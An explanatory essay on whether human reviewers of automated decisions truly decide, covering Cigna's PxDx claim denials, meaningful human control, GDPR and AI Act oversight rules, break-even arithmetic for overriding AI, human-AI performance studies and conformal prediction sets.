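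Some companies have removed the driver's controls. Tesla began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 with the Cybercab. The car has no fixed steering wheel or pedals, so it has to stop safely without a human to take over. On the same day, NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards.

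## When a human decision is final in more than name

The safety operator in Tempe had her foot near the brake and was authorized to use it, but she was not watching the road. People who approve an AI system's decisions at a desk can be in a similar position. Nothing happens until they click, so the decision is formally theirs even if they have not looked at the case.

A person's decision is formally final if they take the last step before the action. It is effectively final if they could have decided otherwise and would have done so had the case called for it. A radiologist who agrees with her software a hundred times in a row may have made an effectively final decision each time, provided she would have objected to a wrong suggestion. If she signs the reports without reading them, her decisions are only formally final.

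### Five conditions

*Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary by the law firm DLA Piper, discusses an EDPS checklist and lists five things a reviewer needs to exercise judgement: authority, information, time, competence and independence. Independence requires, among other things, that reviewers face no penalty for disagreeing with the system.

Suppose a reviewer approves 300 benefit decisions an hour on a program's recommendation, which leaves 12 seconds for each.

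- Authority: the reviewer must be able to change the outcome, and the change must take effect. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, give the example of a doctor who disputes an AI's diagnosis. If the system doesn't then adopt the doctor's version, the doctor has no real control.
- Information: a screen with a name, a score and a button tells the reviewer nothing about circumstances that the program left out.
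- Time: 12 seconds may be enough to spot a missing signature, but not to read a medical history.
- Competence: the reviewer has to know the subject and the program's usual mistakes.
- Freedom from penalty: if approving takes one click but disagreeing takes a five-minute written justification, every disagreement costs the reviewer 25 approvals.

A reviewer who lacks any one of these gains little from the other four. For example, having an hour to read the file doesn't help a reviewer who can't change the result.

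### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

Doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, worked ten times faster than this imagined reviewer. In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal records that the doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. This took about 100 hours in total, compared with the 20,000 hours it would have taken at four minutes per request.

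The software, called PxDx, listed the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for each test or treatment, and it flagged claims that didn't match. Doctors then signed the denials in batches. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. Another doctor denied 121,000 claims in the two months. For comparison, ProPublica cites court testimony in a case involving Aetna, another insurer, that one medical director can rule on 10,000 cases a year.

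Cigna's doctors had medical training and the formal authority to decide, but they had almost no time, and former employees said they saw no patient records. One patient with persistent bone pain had a $350 blood test, which confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which the patient could hardly have documented without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. The second doctor's letter referred to the patient's records, so access to information doesn't help much if the reviewer applies a rule as mechanically as the software.

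Evidence about penalties comes from a different process at Cigna, in which doctors reviewed nurses' recommendations. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, tell the story of Debby Day, who checked files closely and found serious errors. One nurse had recommended refusing an ultrasound of the neck when the patient's injury was to the hip. In 2020, Cigna told Day to raise her productivity score to at least 70% or risk dismissal. The reporters worked out a formula that reproduced 87% of the doctors' scores:

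Score = (cases handled × minutes allotted per case) ÷ minutes worked

Cigna allotted four minutes to each request for advance approval of treatment. If a doctor's score is the allotted time divided by the time spent, a doctor who spent eight minutes on each request would score 50%, and to reach 70% would have to spend no more than about 5.7 minutes.

Cigna disputes much of this. It says it forbids its doctors to rubber-stamp nurses' recommendations, that it used the scores mainly to plan staffing, and that Day is a disgruntled former employee. It also called the description of PxDx incorrect and said the system speeds up payment and applies only after patients have received care. Plaintiffs in a California lawsuit argue that state law requires an individual review of each claim. According to Healthcare Dive, Cigna replied that PxDx is a standard process similar to those of other insurers.

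The former executive who developed PxDx defends it on other grounds, saying that the list identified claims Cigna had a right to deny and that reviewing each one by hand would only add expense. If the list were always right, a careful doctor would have reached the same results. But the doctor's signature would then add nothing, and the patient would still have received a letter that implied a medical judgement nobody had made.

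Appeals are a weak substitute for that judgement. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that the chair of a congressional committee saw the high success rate of appeals as a sign that policyholders were paying bills they shouldn't have to. That rate doesn't measure how many unappealed denials were wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

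It is also hard to tell whether reviewers really make the final decision by counting how often they disagree with the system. As DLA Piper notes, a process with almost no overrides may have an excellent system or reviewers who rely on it too much. Planting known errors, as in the intensive-care simulation, tests much more directly whether reviewers would overrule the system when they should.

### Meaningful human control

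Finality concerns the person at the end of a process, while meaningful human control covers everyone involved, including designers and managers. Liu and Xu recount that the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013, in the debate about autonomous weapons. Governments and researchers still have not agreed on a definition.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give the best-known philosophical account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They observe that a person can be in the loop without being in control, for instance if the job is to press a button whenever a light goes on. They adapt John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. From this they derive two necessary conditions for control, tracking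 and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is what the system would do if things were different. If a reason R calls for an action A, then:

- If R held, the system would do A.
- If R did not hold, the system would not do A.

A good record isn't enough to pass the test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs and made no mistakes on new pictures. It relied on snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf, so it fails the second part of the test.

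Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The idea is modelled on the drunk driver, who may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash but is responsible because of the earlier choice to drink. Tracing can fail even when everyone means well, because one group may have the knowledge while another has the sense of responsibility. The programmers of a weapon may know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

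Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A self-driving car could be under meaningful human control if it reliably followed the traffic rules set by a public authority. Engineers could also change the road, since a car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still satisfy the tracking condition in a lane that keeps cyclists out.

On this account, PxDx was under human control if the relevant reasons are those of the executives who built it. They understood the system, and it responded to their reasons, which included saving money. But the control belonged to them, not to the doctors who signed. If the relevant reasons are the patients' medical needs, the system fails the tracking condition, because it could not respond to anything outside its list. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can disagree about whose reasons are relevant, and that a system under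 meaningful human control can still serve bad ends. Their account is therefore more useful for identifying who is responsible for a system than for judging whether its final reviewer has any influence.

### What a reviewer's answer can change

Chiodo and colleagues describe that influence more exactly with their model of the human as an oracle. The mathematical idea behind it is reduction, which means solving one problem with the help of answers to another. Let x be the case, M(x) what the machine works out from it, and f(q) the person's answer to a question q. The three arrangements that they illustrated with a route planner then look like this for a loan:

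| Arrangement | How the result arises | Loan example | The person's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring (a total function) | Result = M(x) | The program refuses the loan, and the clerk can only let this stand or halt the process | Can block the result but not change it |
| Endpoint action (a many-one reduction) | Result = f(M(x)) | The program summarises the applicant's finances, and the clerk decides | Chooses the result, using what the program presents |
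| Involved interaction (a Turing reduction) | The machine asks repeatedly, and later questions can depend on earlier answers | The program asks whether the postcode should count, then what could replace a missing credit history | Shapes the result along the way |

Imagining a different clerk helps show the difference. In trivial monitoring, any result that comes out is the same whoever the clerk is. In endpoint action, two clerks can reach different decisions from the same summary. In involved interaction, the questions they get may differ too.

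The model covers only half of effective finality, because it describes what a person's answers could change but not how the person would answer. If a Cigna doctor could have approved any claim in a batch, the arrangement would be endpoint action on paper. But if the doctor denies every claim that the software flags, f(q) is "deny" for every q, and the result depends on the software alone. The process then becomes trivial monitoring again, even though its design hasn't changed.

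People who have real influence over an outcome can also fail to use it when the machine is right. In April 2025, an AI scanner at the Melbourne Cricket Ground flagged two men for a further check, but security staff did not check them with a metal detector, and the men brought in firearms. The staff had full power over the result, but Chiodo and colleagues suggest that fatigue and a long run of false alarms may have led them to stop taking the scanner seriously.

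Chiodo and colleagues recommend involved interaction where possible, because with each question the person learns something about what the machine is doing and gets a chance to correct it. But after many exchanges, it becomes hard to say whose contribution caused a mistake. Their argument is almost entirely theoretical, and they acknowledge that a long series of small questions may barely change the result. A reviewer with 12 seconds per case would probably click through ten questions without thinking much about any of them.

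### When a score is already the decision

European data protection law has faced the same problem. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation might hope to avoid this rule by having a person take the last step.

The EU Court of Justice closed off much of that route in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and passes the scores to banks, which decide whether to lend. The Court looked at the whole process, not only at who decided last, and held that producing the score can itself be the automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, emphasise that this is true even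 if the person responsible at the bank has full power to decide otherwise.

Suppose bank staff refuse every applicant whose score from a credit agency is below 90 and accept everyone else. The staff formally make thousands of decisions, but anyone who knows the scores can predict all of them, so for practical purposes the agency has made the decisions.

The ruling doesn't prohibit such scores. Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. People must then have safeguards such as the chance to ask for human intervention and contest the result. It remains unclear how strong the reliance on a score has to be. A bank whose decisions match the score 95% of the time may be following it, or may have reached the same view after looking at each file. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it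 almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human really made a decision.

### Human oversight in the AI Act

*Article 14* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Another clause covers stopping the system and belongs under emergency stops.

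Article 26 adds that deployers, the organisations that use the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The two articles directly address authority, information and competence. They don't mention time or freedom from penalty, although a regulator could treat both as part of the necessary support.

The strictest rule in Article 14 concerns remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each missed 10% of false matches independently, only 1% would get past both. But two people looking at the same misleading image are likely to make the same mistake, and Skitka's pairs of students made as many errors as students working alone. Checking separately may help, as long as neither person relaxes because the other is checking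 too. There is also a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the rule doesn't apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law, even though a false match in these areas can lead to someone being detained.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in 2026, changed the timetable for these duties. It began as a Commission proposal to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. The proposal moved the start from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

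South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, the act requires a mechanism for human intervention and supervision in "high-impact" uses such as healthcare and hiring. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $21,000, and the government has promised not to fine companies for at least a year.

### Whether awareness is enough

Laux and Ruschemeier object that the AI Act requires awareness of automation bias when awareness may not correct it. A provider could read the clause as a duty to put a warning in the manual. The duty also falls on providers, who control the interface and the instructions, when it should fall on deployers instead or as well, because they control workloads, training and working conditions, which also contribute to over-reliance. The earlier experiment with Pakistani physicians gives some support to the doubt about awareness,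 since wrong advice lowered their scores despite their training.

Article 14 doesn't apply to a system if its provider decides, by its own assessment, that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it isn't intended to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. This exemption holds even if the people using the system come to follow it without thinking.

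Laux and Ruschemeier themselves set out most of the replies. Awareness of automation bias is only one item on Article 14's list, which also includes the ability to interpret and override the output. Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, so a warning that changed nothing would not satisfy it. The duty in Article 26 to provide competent and well-supported staff can be read as covering automation bias, which would make deployers responsible for addressing it too. Researchers are still unsure what reduces the bias, so a law that prescribed a particular remedy might lock in the wrong one. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that technical standards under the Act should refer to the current state of research, which would let the requirements change with the evidence.

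These replies make the Act look stronger than the wording of the clause suggests, but they depend on how regulators and courts interpret the Act. The problem of proof also remains. One wrong approval doesn't show that a reviewer was biased, because a careful person could have made the same mistake. Sometimes it isn't clear that the approval was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring program whose provider promises that women's selection rate will be at least 80% of men's. If it selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, below the promised rate, but a reviewer who looks at the candidates might reasonably find the selection fair.

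Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine how the reviewers worked, including the time stamps on their decisions. At Cigna, the average review time of 1.2 seconds was strong evidence that doctors weren't reading the files, but an average of two minutes would be much harder to interpret.

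## Should a person have the last word?

The AI Act and similar laws assume that people should be able to overrule AI systems. But a reviewer with all the time, information and authority she needs can still make worse decisions than the software. The case for giving her the final decision usually rests on four claims:

- People catch errors that the AI makes.
- They correct more errors than they add.
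- Someone must answer for the decision.
- The people it affects have a claim to be judged by a person.

A better AI system could make the claims about errors false, but the claims about responsibility and being judged by a person could hold even if the AI were more accurate than any human.

### Catching the AI's errors

Clinicians catch many AI errors, as the intensive-care doctors did when they stopped most of the unsafe doses. But a reviewer can correct an error only if she knows or notices something the software missed.

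*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who treat an AI's recommendation as independent of their own information, as the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues did. Working with the AI can improve these people's decisions or make them worse, depending on how much their information overlaps with the AI's and how capable the AI is.

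*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether a doctor avoids an AI's mistake depends heavily on what the doctor already knows. In the experiment, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. After each question, they saw an AI's answer with the passages it cited and could change their own answer. The AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 cases. The physicians gave the right final answer in 31 of those 92, and in all 31 they had been right before they saw the AI's answer. In the 44 cases where the physician's first answer and the AI's answer were both wrong, no physician ended up right.

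A doctor answering written questions has little chance to use information the software lacks. At the bedside she can examine the patient and ask about things nobody has recorded, so the claim that people catch errors is more convincing there than when she and the software work from the same image.

### Correcting more errors than they add

A person who corrects some of the AI's errors can still lower accuracy by overruling it when it is right. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *c* the share of its errors that the person corrects, and *o* the share of its right answers that the person wrongly overrides. With the person making the final decision, the share of right decisions is:

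a × (1 − o) + (1 − a) × c

The AI alone would get a share *a* right. Subtracting that from the expression above leaves the person's contribution:

(1 − a) × c − a × o

This is positive only if (1 − a) × c is greater than a × o, which means:

c > a × o ÷ (1 − a)

Suppose an AI gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and a reviewer wrongly overrides 2% of those right answers, or 18. She must then correct more than 18% of the AI's 100 errors to improve accuracy. That percentage rises steeply as the AI improves, because she has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to override by mistake.

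| AI's accuracy | AI errors in 1,000 cases | Right answers spoiled (o = 2%) | Share of errors she must correct to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 16 | 8% |
| 90% | 100 | 18 | 18% |
| 95% | 50 | 19 | 38% |
| 98% | 20 | 19.6 | 98% |
| 99% | 10 | 19.8 | Impossible |

When an AI is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who corrects every error will still lower accuracy if she also overrides more than about 1% of the right answers.

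The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study corrected 34% of the AI's errors, but they would have had to correct 73% to match its accuracy. The study's published counts imply that the AI was right in 87.5% of cases, which is what the physicians would have scored by accepting every answer. They scored 82.6% with its help, which is still far better than the 70.8% they managed alone. By the same counts, they ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where the AI was right (10%). In 61 of those 67 cases, the physician had started with a wrong answer and did not adopt the AI's right one, so over-reliance was not the main reason for the shortfall.

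The AI in that experiment used Llama-4 Scout, an open model that a clinic could run on its own computers. The same system built on GPT-5 answered 93% of a larger set of questions correctly. If physicians overrode the GPT-5 version's correct answers as often as they did in the experiment, they would lower its accuracy even if they corrected all its errors. They might override a better system less often.

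The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are. If an uncorrected AI error does *H* times as much harm as a wrong override, the condition becomes:

c > a × o ÷ ((1 − a) × H)

If an AI is right 98% of the time and a reviewer overrides 2% of its right answers, she has to correct 98% of its errors to break even, assuming all mistakes count the same. But if the AI's errors are missed cancers and her wrong overrides only lead to an extra scan, an AI error might be 10 times as harmful (*H* = 10), and she would have to correct 9.8%. A reviewer can therefore lower accuracy and still make patients safer. She can also raise accuracy and make patients less safe, for example if she tends to overrule the software when it recommends urgent treatment.

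### Comparing people, AI and both together

Before chatbots became common, researchers had already found that people with AI often do worse than AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly:

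g = (average score of one group − average score of the other) ÷ standard deviation

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). The combination did better than both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

The table sets two tasks from one of those experiments, which used the same design for both, beside the skin questions.

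| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Answering questions on skin conditions | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. In the formula's terms, they correct many errors and change few right answers to wrong ones. This is a hypothesis, and the experiments covered only tasks that the AI could do by itself.

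The pattern has persisted with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, nearly all absent from the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from far fewer results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. The team did only small checks of the agents' work.

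Trials with doctors suggest the same. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the 2024 trial in which doctors with GPT-4 did hardly better than doctors without it, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials. In a 2025 trial on managing patients, doctors with GPT-4 did better than those without it, and in a 2026 trial doctors improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Neither showed that doctors with AI did better than the AI alone.

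*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) is the most informative comparison because it shows what doctors and AI systems each missed. It uses 100 cases taken from written questions that general doctors had sent to specialists. Specialists rated thousands of possible actions by how much good or harm each would do. In a randomised study, 101 American physicians wrote plans for six cases each, with or without AI. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but the plans still scored below those of many AI systems working alone.

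The physicians often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them, and GPT-5.4 missed some good actions that the physicians thought of. If the physicians had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians' actual plans and GPT-5.4's.

Wu and colleagues' scoring may exaggerate the AI's lead because they often counted an action as missing if a plan only implied it, which penalises doctors who write briefly. Following the AI systems' advice could also cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and most of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

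All these experiments used written cases, in which someone had already collected and described the relevant facts. They show that a doctor who reviews an AI's answer to such a case may make the answer less accurate, but not that an AI could run a clinic without a doctor.

### Real patients and real roads

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a smaller human role in breast screening. An AI system scored each woman's mammograms for risk from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and the usual two read those scored 10.

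The final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) favour AI-supported screening. Of the cancers found at screening or before the next one, screening caught about 80% in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women correctly got the all-clear, according to the medical reference service epocrates, so the extra detections did not come from recalling more healthy women. AI support also reduced radiologists' reading by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

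The trial gives good evidence that, for most women, one radiologist with AI can replace two without it. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial does not show what would happen if the AI decided alone.

Waymo analyzed 271 million driverless miles covered by its own robotaxis. It claims they had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). That implies about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. In *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, Loupia (2026) reports that the difference was larger still for pedestrians and cyclists, but cautions that the results depend on the method.

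The result depends heavily on which human drivers Waymo's cars are compared with, and Waymo benefits if its cars look safer. An independent study found a smaller but still large difference over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

Both studies compare driverless cars with human drivers, not with the same cars under supervision, so they can't show directly whether a supervisor would help. They do suggest that helping would be hard. On Waymo's figures, its cars have one injury crash in about 1.5 million miles. A supervisor would have to stay alert over that distance for one chance to prevent such a crash, and would have to prevent more crashes than they caused by intervening. Crash counts also leave out other failures, such as cars that stop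 and block a road.

### Answering for the decision

When software refuses someone a loan or a car injures a pedestrian, the victim needs somebody who can explain what happened, put it right and accept the blame. Giving a person the final decision seems to guarantee that there will be somebody to do this. The main objection is that this person may be blamed for something they couldn't control.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human operator closest to a failure with the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator is a "moral crumple zone" who takes the blame for a failure they could do little to prevent, which protects the technology and its makers.

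One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They then shut off pumps that should have been left running. Early newspaper reports blamed human error, but managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters that started the accident, and designers had built a control room that misled the operators.

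Rules can create a crumple zone. Elish explains that an aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly, under its certification, as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot's failure counts as a malfunction. Within days of the Tempe crash, the city's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the operator could face charges, long before the NTSB's report listed the company's failures.

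Operators can also deserve some of the blame, as the one in Tempe did for streaming a show. Elish accepts that holding humans accountable is reasonable, and she gives a counterexample to her own thesis. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on the manufacturer rather than the technicians, who could not have seen the fault. Investigators had months to find it before the story became public. Blame can therefore fall on the right people, but a badly placed human makes this less likely.

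A company can also be responsible for a product without anyone approving each thing it does, as carmakers are for faulty brakes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition doesn't require case-by-case approval either. The need for someone to be responsible is a good reason to name that person in advance, but it doesn't show that they must make the final decision in every case.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined 41 oversight policies and found two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. Second, the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable, because officials can point to the human who is supposed to catch the errors. As a result, vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm.

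Green would put the burden on institutions instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and show evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. An agency could still leave a decision mostly to an algorithm if it could justify doing so.

One reply is that Green's claim about people's abilities is too general, because reviewers did well in the intensive-care simulation and when classifying birds. Green's proposal allows for such cases, since it would require evidence about each use, but they weaken the argument against oversight rules as a whole.

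Another reply is that whether oversight rules do harm depends on what agencies would do without them. If an agency would have dropped a bad algorithm, the rule did harm by making the algorithm acceptable. If the agency would have used it anyway, a hurried reviewer who catches one error in ten is better than none, as long as she doesn't overturn too many correct decisions. Which case is more common is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies between agencies. Green's alternative is also open to carelessness, because an agency can write an impressive justification without much thought, just as a reviewer can approve a decision without checking it.

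### A claim to be judged by a person

Some people would object to a machine's decision about them even if it were accurate and a company took responsibility for it. Reuben Binns, whose work Green cites, gives a reason based on individual justice, the idea that each case deserves judgement on its own merits. Software generalises from earlier cases, whereas a person can recognise when a detail makes the usual pattern irrelevant, for example that the painkillers that raised a patient's NarxCare score were for a pet.

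The legal scholar Aziz Huq, whom Green cites for the opposing view, argues against a general right to a human decision. He says human judges and officials also generalise, often from prejudice, and their reasoning can be as hard to inspect as a program's. He thinks people have a better claim to a well-designed machine decision. A defendant gains little from having a human decide if a tired judge overrules an accurate prediction and keeps them in jail.

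The case for giving a person the last word seems stronger for some decisions than for others. Nothing a patient says can change whether a shadow on her mammogram is cancer, and she probably wants the most accurate reading, whether a doctor or an AI system produces it. Whether she should have surgery depends partly on what she values. A decision about welfare or a prison sentence may also depend on the affected person's explanation, and on whether an official owes that person a hearing.

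Even there, the claim may require only that a person hears her at some point. The software could decide first and a human could reconsider on request, much as the GDPR provides for some automated decisions. Reviewers could then spend their time on people who think the software has misjudged them. But Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, and those least able to write an appeal may need a human most. A right to appeal is therefore a reasonable substitute for an initial human decision only if appealing is easy.

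### Dividing the cases

An organisation can let the AI decide some cases alone and give the rest to people, as Jia and colleagues propose for biopsies. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes an early version of Agarwal and colleagues' study of radiologists. That version concluded that, unless radiologists stopped misjudging the AI's predictions, it would be best to assign cases either to a radiologist or to the AI, but rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

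*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) describes a later experiment on checking facts online that led to a similar policy. People made less effort when they saw a confident prediction from the AI, but they also gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement. The best policy let the AI decide when it was confident, and gave people the uncertain cases together with its prediction. Showing them the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases.

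The break-even condition explains why this can work. Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. It makes 16 errors in the 800 cases where it is confident and 84 in the 200 where it is uncertain. A reviewer corrects 40% of its errors and overrides 5% of its right answers.

| Cases | AI errors | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Reviewer's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 confident | 16 | 6 | 39 | −33 |
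| 200 uncertain | 84 | 34 | 6 | +28 |
| All 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 45 | −5 |

If she reviews everything, the number of right decisions falls from 900 to 895. If she reviews only the uncertain cases, it rises to 928 and she does a fifth of the work. The example assumes she is equally good at both kinds of case, but uncertain cases are probably harder for her too, which would reduce the gain.

Evidence for dividing tasks between people and AI in practice is still limited. Only three of the experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, and their average gain could have been due to chance. In the 2026 update, experiments that divided the work had better results, but they may have differed in other ways. MASAI applied the idea cautiously, using the AI's scores to decide how many radiologists should read a scan.

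The scheme also depends on the AI's confidence being a reliable guide to its accuracy. Classifiers can be wrong with high confidence, and no reviewer would see the 16 errors in the confident group. An organisation could check a random sample, but a 5% sample of those 800 cases would contain only 40 cases and, on average, less than one error. The organisation would need many thousands of cases to notice that the error rate had doubled. Staff who see only difficult cases may also lose their sense of what a normal one looks like, as Bainbridge's plant operators lost touch with a process they no longer controlled.

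Somebody also has to set the confidence threshold above which the AI acts alone. A hospital that lowers the threshold saves its doctors' time but exposes more patients to errors that nobody will review. The manager who sets it decides for thousands of patients at once, usually with more time and information than a doctor has for any one of them. It makes more sense to hold that manager responsible for the results than to hold a doctor responsible for cases the doctor never saw.

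## Presenting several options instead of one answer

An organisation that leaves its uncertain cases to people still has to decide what to show them. The main argument for listing several options is that a reviewer must choose one before anything can happen, which takes at least some comparison, whereas a busy reviewer can approve a single answer without considering any other. Such lists correspond to levels 2 and 3 of the ten-level scale.

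Lists can also widen what a person considers. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor with limited time to judge a photograph of a patient's skin. Without a list, the conditions that come to mind may depend on which cases the doctor has seen recently.

When several options are defensible, as in early prostate cancer, listing them also protects the patient's autonomy because it shows him that he has a choice. He still needs to know what each option would mean for him.

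### Four designs

Suppose a patient arrives short of breath. Software could offer the doctor options in four ways:

- A ranked list gives the likeliest diagnoses in order.
- An unranked list gives the same diagnoses without the order.
- A prediction set gives every diagnosis that passes a statistical test, so its length varies from patient to patient. The designer chooses how often the true diagnosis should be in the set, such as 90% of the time.
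- Evaluative AI, which the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in 2023, recommends nothing. The doctor picks a diagnosis to consider, and the software shows the evidence for and against it.

A ranked list is the easiest to use, but the doctor can take the top item and ignore the rest. Removing the order makes that harder but also hides which diagnosis the system ranked most likely.

Evaluative AI requires the most work from the doctor, and if she is short of time she may look up only the diagnosis she already favours. Showing evidence on both sides is weak protection if the software also presents arguments favouring one answer. In Rahman and colleagues' investment experiment, every company came with a case for and a case against, but a chatbot's arguments for one ranking still changed many people's minds.

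### How conformal prediction builds a set

Most classifiers give each possible answer a number that looks like a probability, but these numbers are often unreliable. A designer who wants 90% coverage can't simply add up the top answers until they reach 90%. Conformal prediction, which Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2005, gets around this by checking the classifier against cases with known answers. Hullman and colleagues describe a common version that works as follows:

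1. Set aside some calibration cases that the classifier did not learn from and whose true diagnoses are known.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the classifier did badly on that case.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position k as the threshold.
4. For a new patient, work out the score that each possible diagnosis would have if it were the true one. Put every diagnosis that scores at or below the threshold in the set.

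The position of the threshold is:

k = ⌈(n + 1) × (1 − α)⌉

Here n is the number of calibration cases, α is the share of misses the designer accepts, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

Suppose a hospital has 99 calibration cases and wants 90% coverage, so α is 0.1. Then k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, and the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new patient will contain every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. For the patient who is short of breath, it might look like this:

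| Diagnosis | Classifier's probability | Score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.42 | 0.58 | Yes |
| Heart failure | 0.25 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Blood clot in the lung | 0.18 | 0.82 | Yes |
| Asthma | 0.10 | 0.90 | No |
| Collapsed lung | 0.05 | 0.95 | No |

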